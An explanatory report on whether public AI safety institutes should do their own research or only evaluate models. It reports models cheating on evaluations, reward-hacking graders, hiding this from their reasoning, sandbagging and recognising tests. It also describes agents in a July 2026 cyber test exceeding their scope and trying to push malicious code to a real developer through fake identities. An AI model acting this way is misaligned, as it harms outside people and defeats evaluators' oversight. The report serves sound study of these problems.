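# Should AI safety institutes do their own research or only evaluate models?

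## What do AI safety institutes do, and where does evaluation end and research begin?

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed technical body that assesses the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff test AI models, usually with the permission of the companies that train them (the developers), and report their findings to ministers, the companies and sometimes the public. Most institutes have no power to regulate. Some also do their own research, including on how to make models safer, and people in AI policy disagree about whether they should. Supporters argue that a public body without its own researchers ends up answering only the questions other people have chosen. Opponents think institutes should test models and get governments and companies to act together, and leave the rest to universities, charities and the developers.

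Several AI safety institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members announced a new focus on measurement in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

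### Why governments built them

In 2023 only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced AI systems, and most of the testing took place inside the companies that had built them, where outsiders could not check the results. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), presented to Parliament at the institute's founding, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave this as one reason for acting. Another was that tests bearing on national security, such as whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. A third was that ministers would struggle to write sensible policy for a technology they understood poorly. The release of ChatGPT had caught them off guard, and the new institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

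Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of a two-day summit it hosted for governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. It built the institute out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that had existed since the spring. The governments at the summit shared an ambition to invest in public capacity for testing "and other safety research", according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By 2026 the international network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026).

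The UK government's launch documents gave different impressions of how much research its AI Safety Institute would do. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release, described a hub "tasked with testing the safety of emerging types of AI". The ministry's longer paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating AI systems, driving foundational safety research, and helping information flow between governments, companies and the public. The ministry argued that evaluations alone are "not sufficient", because tests may have fundamental limits and because governing AI takes more than measuring risk.

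### What counts as research

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes as developers release new ones. The ministry acknowledged in 2023 that people disagree about the term. It also kept single-purpose systems in scope if they could do serious harm.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The ministry added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam and that its institute would not decide which models companies may release. Its first priorities for testing were abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and behaviour that might lead to loss of human control. Evaluation includes elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Evaluators who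 do too little of this will underestimate what the model can do.

Coordination covers sharing findings, bringing governments and companies together, and helping to write standards. For example, Britain and Australia signed an agreement in Canberra in May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, compare testing practice and perhaps exchange staff.

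Original research is the hardest of these terms to define. It is roughly work meant to produce new general knowledge or methods, rather than a finding about one model. Statisticians have made this kind of distinction for decades to measure how much governments spend on research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for that measurement, counts an activity as research only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The definition also covers purpose, which the University of Oxford's *The standard definition of 'research' from the Frascati Manual* gives as increasing "the stock of knowledge" and finding new uses for it.

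By those conditions, only some of an institute's evaluation work counts as research. A technician who runs a published test on a newly released model works systematically, and others can repeat the test, but the method is neither new nor creative. A team that invents a way to measure an ability nobody has measured before probably meets every condition. Both would describe their work as evaluation, so an institute can do research, as the statisticians define it, without ever trying to make a model safer.

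Evaluation results can also be combined to learn about the whole field. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, with those of the best closed models. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Each test was an ordinary evaluation of one model, but together they showed that the gap was shrinking. That is probably more useful than any single score to a minister who wants to know how long a dangerous ability will remain limited to a few companies.

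*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the best-known description of the early institutes, treats evaluation as part of each of their core functions rather than as a separate one. It covers the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in autumn 2024. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core functions were research, standards and cooperation. Research staff built repeatable ways to study dangerous abilities, and tests that worked could then be used in standards as shared protocols and benchmarks. Test results also gave officials in different countries a common language for cooperation.

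Other lists from the same period kept evaluation and research apart. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, named evaluating systems, conducting foundational research and exchanging information, much as the British ministry had. If these are separate functions, a government could fund testing and drop research without much trouble. The scheme of Araujo and colleagues makes separating the two look harder. It also fits the early record better, since much of the institutes' research at the time was on evaluations. But the scheme describes three young organisations and does not prescribe what institutes should do. Even those three fitted it unevenly. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development.

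### Five activities, and three meanings of "only evaluate"

Dividing "evaluation" and "research" into smaller activities makes the disagreement easier to see. The five activities below are ordered roughly by how far each is from plain testing, starting with the closest.

1. Running existing tests. The UK institute has put models through HarmBench, a public benchmark that outside researchers built to check whether models refuse harmful requests.
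2. Building new tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it made through a partnership with the US center. Its purpose is to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
3. Evaluation science, meaning research on how to test models validly. One example is NIST AI 800-3, a publication in which NIST argues that evaluators get more valid statistics when they adopt an explicit model for analysing their results.
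4. Mitigation research, which looks for ways to make models safer. It includes safeguards against misuse and alignment, the effort to make models act as intended. In February 2025 the British government gave its institute a criminal misuse team, whose tasks included finding methods to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI.
5. Funding other people's research. The UK institute's Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants did this for outside researchers.

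The third item is the least familiar, so a made-up example may help. A model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. If the evaluators care only about those 200 questions, the choice of questions adds no margin of error. If the questions represent a much larger class of similar ones, that choice adds a margin of about six percentage points either way, and two models that scored 70% and 74% might be equally good. The right interpretation depends on what the evaluators want to claim, and working that out is research, even though it produces neither a safer model nor a new test. NIST is also collecting comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system's help than without it.

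The rungs of the ladder don't always depend on the ones below. An institute could hand out grants, the last activity, while running only borrowed tests. Some work also falls between rungs. In 2024 the UK institute was exploring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Part of that work concerns what evidence a test can supply, and part concerns what a developer would have to build before the argument could succeed.

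People who want institutes to "only evaluate" can mean quite different things. Some want them only to run existing tests. Such an institute is cheap and quick to set up, but it depends on others to notice new dangers and devise ways of measuring them. Japan came close to this approach in 2024, when it planned to use tests and research from its foreign partners. The argument against it is that a government may not be able to trust the results of a test it did not help design.

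Others would let an institute build its own tests but go no further. That position depends on whether anyone can design a good test without studying what makes tests good. The question matters because models can cheat. The US center has written about cheating in evaluations of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and an evaluator who has not studied the problem may miss cheating or mistake it for skill.

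The broadest version of "only evaluate" includes evaluation science but excludes mitigation research. An institute with that remit already employs scientists, publishes methods and sets a research agenda, so the remaining dispute is whether a public body should also help solve the problems it finds. That depends on whether universities and developers would do the work anyway, whether it would pull staff away from testing, and whether an institute can fairly judge a safeguard it helped design. On the first point, the British ministry said in 2023 that its institute would concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward.

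People who would have institutes only run borrowed tests are therefore further from those who would include evaluation science than the second group is from outright defenders of research. Slogans about evaluation versus research obscure this. The UK institute now describes its work as conducting research and developing and testing mitigations. The US center's published mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, mostly covers evaluations, guidelines and voluntary agreements, though its opening sentence mentions "collaborative research". Neither description shows how staff divide their time among these kinds of work.

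### Independent of whom?

Both sides also appeal to independence, and the word has at least three meanings here.

Independence from developers means that a company cannot shape the findings or block the test. Institutes are weak on this because they mostly rely on voluntary pre-deployment access, meaning a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Both accounts can be true because companies decide which models to share, so an institute may have excellent access one month and none to a particular model the next.

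Independence from the government of the day is a separate matter. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute in February 2025, he also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Fifteen months earlier, biased outputs had been among the institute's founding priorities for testing. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which may have been true of most of it, but he had shown that a minister could change its agenda in a speech. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describes how Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the institute's parent ministry in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, even closer to the centre of power.

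Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the US center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, though others think the closeness could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), nonetheless calls the center an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Burnham used "independent" just as loosely at the end of November 2026, when he offered AI companies the UK institute's help with "independent evaluation" of their models. In the same announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said that he had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. The evaluation he offered is independent of the companies but not of him.

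The remaining sense is separation from a regulator, meaning that the people who test do not also make or enforce the rules. Most institutes have this separation. The British ministry said its institute "is not a regulator", and Araujo and colleagues thought the early institutes had avoided a good deal of bureaucracy and political trouble because they lacked regulatory powers.

Since most institutes are part of a ministry or government agency, few are independent in all three senses, and increasing one kind of independence can reduce another. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and sanction them, so it depends less on their goodwill, but it has these powers because it is itself the regulator. A LabourList opinion piece, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), proposed making the UK institute a regulator too. That could give its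 testers a legal right to test models they now have to ask for, but it would also make them part of the body that punishes the companies they test.

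## Can an institute evaluate models well without doing research?

Suppose a minister asks whether a new AI model could help a small criminal gang break into a company's computer network. To answer, an institute has to choose exactly which danger to test for, turn it into tasks, get the model to perform as well as it can on them, score the results, and work out what the scores mean for real companies. Technicians could do much of this from a manual, but each of the five steps includes something nobody yet knows how to do reliably. An institute without researchers would have to wait for someone else to work it out.

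### Choosing a risk and designing the tasks

Evaluators normally begin by listing the ways a system could cause harm. They then design tests that stand in for the harmful act, which *Declare and Justify* (2024) calls "proxy tasks". Listing is fairly routine for familiar crimes, since police and intelligence agencies already know how gangs get into networks, but much harder for dangers that nobody has met yet. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) offers practical advice on getting from such a list to a test, with examples from cybersecurity. Evaluators also have to assume that a model that fails the proxy task would fail at the harmful act. If the proxy task is badly chosen, that assumption can be wrong without anybody noticing.

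The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first used public "capture the flag" challenges as stand-ins for real cyberattacks. In these puzzles, a hacker looks for a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that a company's defenders would have in place. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a variety of operating systems and defensive software. One of them, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps, so evaluators can see how far a model gets even when it doesn't finish.

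Running a model on a finished range is routine, but deciding what a realistic range should contain is not, and the answer soon goes out of date. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved both of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) ranges from start to finish, though not on every attempt. Once the best model can finish a range, evaluators need a harder one to measure the next model. AISI spent thousands of hours building its first suites of tests, so it can't replace them easily.

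### What fifty failures show

Suppose the institute has its range, and the model fails all 50 attempts to take it over. The institute can then tell the minister, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is below about 6%, but not that the model can't do it. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At any higher rate, 50 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Statisticians approximate this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 6% here.

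A 6% ceiling isn't very comforting, because at that rate a gang making 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of getting in at least once. To bring the ceiling down to 1%, the institute would need 300 failures in a row. All of this is textbook material, and a technician could do it.

The bound holds only for the model, instructions, tools and time limit that the first team tested. Suppose a second team gives the same model ten times as long to work and a way to keep notes on what it has tried, and it succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts. That is a success rate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%, which is entirely above the first team's upper bound. Both teams calculated correctly, but the first measured what the model does under tight limits that a patient criminal wouldn't impose.

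The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a wrong setting makes the task impossible, all 50 attempts fail for the same reason and the 6% figure is meaningless. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, mentions a cyber evaluation that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve.

The second team's work is elicitation, and McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, measured how much difference it can make. They tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, letting the models submit answers repeatedly and use far more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the token cap from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average. That figure is rough, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied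 widely. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so AISI had not found the limit of what those models can do.

A bigger budget doesn't always raise scores. Nearly doubling it on a set of programming tasks added 0.3 points, and scores on a set of medical conversations hardly changed. Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, repeated tries added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. Which test is fairer depends on the crime, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while somebody following a model's advice on chemistry may not.

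An institute can follow the main practical recommendation without doing any research, by reporting scores across a range of budgets rather than at a single one. It would still have to decide when to stop testing, and there is no settled rule for that. It also couldn't safely keep last year's limits, because newer models generally did better with large budgets, and a fixed limit may understate the abilities of each generation by more than it did for the last. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In late 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting it.

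### Scoring models that cheat

Scoring can go wrong even for hacking puzzles, where it looks like the easiest step. The model submits a hidden string and a program checks it. But a model can sometimes get the string in a way the evaluators meant to rule out, and then a correct answer is no evidence of hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI reported attempted cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, by every model it had checked. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that was outside the scope of the task or against the rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

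To find the cases, AISI's staff built an AI monitor that reads the full record of a run and flags cheating. They revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The true rates are probably higher, because the monitor misses some cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

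Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model afterwards, because models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so evaluators who relied on that reasoning would also have missed cases.

The US center also searched its old records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sorted the cases into two groups: those in which a model came across the answer instead of working it out, and those in which it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. Cheating succeeded in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the test and the type of cheating. The British figures are much higher, but AISI counted failed attempts too, while the center counted only runs in which cheating produced a passing score.

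Even a few percent can matter. If the model cheated undetected on two of the 50 attempts in the example, a result of zero would become 4%, and the minister would be told that the model can do something it perhaps can't. Cheating inflates a score while weak elicitation lowers it, and both may affect the same test without the evaluator knowing which effect is larger.

AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to check for cheating before publishing capability results, and they know of no cheating that they missed. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Using a monitor built by someone else to check transcripts is now close to routine. Hamin and Edelman recommend it, and AISI offers free software for analysing transcripts. It is an open question how to catch a more capable model that cheats in a new way and leaves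 no trace in its reasoning.

### From a score to a risk in the world

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that they are much less certain how far an ability carries over from one setting to another. They can calculate a margin of error for similar tasks from the same set, but not for how well results on a simulated network predict what the model could do on a real hospital network that staff are monitoring.

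To answer the minister, they would also need to estimate how much uplift the model gives the gang. NIST did not publish its first public draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 24 November. Of the five steps, this is probably the one where an institute could delegate the least to a technician.

Evaluation is harder still when it tests how a model will behave rather than what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, described tests of this kind as "still nascent". One difficulty is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test, and models can be quite good at picking up clues. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed inside a closed test environment, identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite the staff's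 countermeasures. AISI's investigation of an accident in its own cyber tests provided more detailed evidence.

### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models and two cyber ranges, and the agents went beyond the task in 10 of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. The person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

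The accident was partly a side effect of AISI's attempt to see the most the models could do. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and they didn't break out of the test environment. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

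Outsiders disagreed about how badly this reflected on the institute. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too criticised the monitoring. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asked why AISI was running such tests without better controls four days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents.

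AISI also had a warning from its own research. The cheating study, published on 21 July, four days before the incident began, described a model that had used the open internet to run code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI still left internet access open for the new tests, and it conceded that it hadn't reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. An institute that does its own research can still be slow to act on the findings.

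After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its testing. AISI tightened control over internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre helped. Staff also searched old records for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

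### Why the agents did it

On 23 October AISI published a study of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the worst case from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, using a simulator to supply all the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. They edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it directly about the situation.

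With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and actions, though for some of them the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

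Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model carry on. They suspect that training which favours finishing tasks is responsible, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

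They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a freak event. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

Test recognition can distort these numbers in either direction. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting back were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic may have made the newer models safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which. Anthropic did its own analysis,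 and the two organisations disagree about why the newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### What could an institute without researchers have done?

An institute that did no research could still have done quite a lot. The security team caught the incident, and engineers and managers can end the runs, warn the people affected, pause the tests and install better controls. The institute could have turned to others to find the causes. Anthropic ran its own replays, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time when replayed from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

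An institute without researchers would have run into difficulty when Anthropic gave its explanation. A minister would want to know whether the newer models are really safer, and Anthropic, which sells them, has an obvious interest in the answer. AISI could question Anthropic's account because it had run its own experiments. Without researchers, an institute would have had to accept the account or wait for METR, a private body that may be busy with other work. This is probably the best argument in the episode for having researchers on staff. They would need to be able to study how models behave under test, which is a narrower skill than knowing how to make models safer.

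### Could an institute buy or borrow proven tests?

Perhaps AI institutes could evaluate models using methods developed by others, just as governments reuse crash tests for new cars and hospital laboratories can buy standard tests from manufacturers. To some extent they already can. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing test environments. A small country has little reason to develop all of this again itself.

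Tests of AI models go out of date much faster than car crash tests, which stay useful for years because the physics of collisions doesn't change. According to AISI's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Solutions to public challenges also end up online, where models can find them. An institute that borrows a test has to notice when the test has stopped working, which takes much of the skill needed to build one.

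Buying tests has its own problems, as two developers found in the summer of 2026. A fault in a test scenario from Irregular, a security company that runs evaluations for AI developers, let models reach the internet. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had got into real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that Anthropic then paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had told its model that it had no internet access, and the model exploited a real website, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Irregular attributed the incidents disclosed by its customers to the same fault.

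AISI's own tests had faults too, so building tests in-house does not solve the problem. The SC Media commentary points out that a buyer may be unable to find out, months later, whether its own results came from a faulty configuration. Anthropic could at least search its own records, and it had the staff to do it. An institute that had bought only a final score would have had to trust the supplier.

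The smaller members of the international network could probably borrow tests instead of doing their own research, as long as a few other institutes keep producing new ones and each borrower employs some people who can tell a good test from an outdated one. If every institute only borrowed, they would all depend on developers and their contractors for methods as well as models. The research they would lack is mostly evaluation science. None of the five steps requires an institute to invent safeguards or alignment methods, so an institute that does that work needs a reason other than good testing.

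## Why might a governance body need its own research to set its own agenda?

The minister who worried about hacking gangs already knew what to ask, because criminals were breaking into company networks long before AI. Other dangers are less obvious. No minister would have asked how often models cheat in tests until somebody had caught them doing it. The most ambitious argument for in-house research concerns this earlier stage, when someone has to decide which questions are worth asking. It runs roughly as follows:

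1. Developers know most about their own models.
2. Whoever does the research decides which risks people notice and measure.
3. A body that only applies other people's methods therefore inherits their priorities.
4. So a public body that wants to set its own agenda needs researchers of its own.

Developers know most about how they build their models. The American think tank IFP, which estimated in 2026 what the US center would need to do its job, pointed out that competition leads companies to keep much of their knowledge secret. Policymakers get infrequent briefings, which tend to be sanitised. Even a government with a large institute has to ask the companies. Two days before Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee about AI in November 2026, he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street. Developers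 have less of an advantage in knowing how a finished model behaves, because an outside team with good access can run its own experiments, as AISI did after its July accident.

A former insider lends some support to the claim that researchers decide which risks get noticed. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's research director and then its chief scientist. When he left AISI, Irving (2026) argued in *Reflections on AISI* that safety teams inside AI companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies. Irving, who had once shared their view, put this down to the companies' natural advantage in work that needs their largest models, to their culture, and to "a dose of groupthink".

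AI control may be an example of research that widened the set. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries to get around its restrictions. When AISI began studying it, no developer had such measures, so AISI's researchers had to simulate the defences before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. Irving doesn't say that AISI was the reason they did, and other researchers were working on control too.

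AISI doesn't fully decide its own agenda. Its researchers can bring a risk to a minister's attention, but they can't ensure that the institute keeps working on it. AISI works with the Home Office, police and national security officials to understand how criminals might use AI, and it expects government priorities to alter its research plans. The minister Peter Kyle dropped bias from its research topics in a speech.

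An institute that borrows all its methods is limited more by the gaps in other people's research than by their priorities. It can choose among tests published by universities, charities, companies and other governments, but it can't measure something for which nobody has built a test. IFP gives the example of whether AI systems already running in classified government infrastructure have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which few outsiders could study even if they wanted to.

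The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a government that notices a gap can pay somebody else to fill it, as the US center did when Scale AI built its chemistry benchmark. To do this well, the government needs staff who can spot the gap, describe it precisely enough for someone to work on, and judge the results, but that doesn't mean they must do the research themselves.

### AISI's own reasons

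AISI gave a different reason when it expanded from assessing risks to looking for solutions. In March 2025, it warned in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that models' capabilities were advancing much faster than methods for making them safe. Safeguards against criminals aren't designed to resist a model that deliberately subverts them. Control methods are, but AISI expected them to become unreliable once models were too capable for human auditors to check. Beyond that point, safety would depend on alignment, which aims to make models that don't try to cause harm in the first place. A government could agree that this research is urgent and still leave it to others.

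Two months later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* came closer to the agenda-setting argument. AISI would prioritise risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced models make worse. It would favour solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". One of its teams was to give an independent view of the quality of measurements, both AISI's and other people's, which requires checking borrowed methods rather than assuming they work.

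AISI's alignment team gave the fullest statement, also in May 2025. The team thought researchers were choosing alignment problems badly because it is hard to see how the parts of the problem depend on one another. People therefore pick whatever is theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect other parts that matter just as much. The team planned to sketch the safety case, or structured argument, that a developer would need for a proposed method. It would then turn each gap in the argument into a well-defined problem and pay outside specialists to work on it.

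The team started with debate, a way of training AI systems through a game in which honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on it would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game, played well, rewards correct answers.
- The systems will behave much the same way after release.
- It is safe enough for them to be right most of the time.

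Each claim leads to problems that someone could work on. The second runs into "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest player can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest player would need exponentially longer to refute it. For the fourth, learning theory would usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions will get about a thousand wrong. Those errors might be tolerable if they were scattered at random, but a capable model that could choose where its errors fell might put them where they would do the most damage. The standard theory doesn't cover that case, and learning theorists could work on it without knowing much about the rest of alignment. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists.

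This is a serious plan for setting a whole field's agenda, and it would have outsiders do much of the work. But the choice of debate was hardly neutral, since Irving and colleagues had proposed it in 2018, years before he joined the government. A reader who commented on the team's post didn't expect debate to succeed, though he thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. An institute that hires researchers from AI companies also inherits some of their priorities, but unlike an institute that borrows its agenda, it can argue with them and change course.

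### Do people have to do research to understand it?

The alignment team's plan assumes that somebody in government understands the research well enough to find the gaps. Business scholars have studied whether people in companies must be practising researchers to have this kind of understanding. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company's research produces both discoveries and the ability to use other people's discoveries. They called this ability absorptive capacity and defined it as recognising the value of new outside information, assimilating it and applying it commercially. In their view, it depends mostly on what the company already knows.

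Cohen and Levinthal measured spending on research and development as a share of sales, rather than understanding itself, in 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms between 1975 and 1977. They combined this with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of 11 scientific fields was to technical progress in their industry. They reasoned that if companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more when relevant outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They expected basic science to be harder to absorb than applied science, because nobody has tailored it to a company's needs.

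Spending fit the prediction. In one estimate, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by about 0.08% of sales. Computer science was an exception. It counted as an applied field, but its effect resembled that of some basic sciences. Companies may have had to do more research to keep up with it because it was moving so fast, and AI is moving even faster.

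Manufacturers in the 1970s spent money as if research helped them learn, and plenty of later evidence from companies supports the idea. Zou, Ertug and George, in *The capacity to innovate*, pooled 241 studies and found that absorptive capacity strongly predicts innovation and the transfer of knowledge. But scholars have used the term loosely. *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (2018) separates the effort a company puts into building knowledge from other dimensions of the concept. The distinction matters because a study that measures absorptive capacity by research spending can't also show that the spending created it. Government bodies, which have no sales or rivals, may also learn differently from companies.

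Cohen and Levinthal's theory still gives a government reasons not to rely on a few advisers. They doubted that companies could buy absorptive capacity by hiring staff or consultants, because newcomers take time to learn what an organisation needs. Having one expert explain outside research to everyone else isn't enough either, since colleagues need some background to follow the explanation. When a field changes quickly, it is also hard to predict who in the organisation will need a new finding. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer recognises the signs that it should. An institute that cut its research to save money might likewise not notice that it was falling behind.

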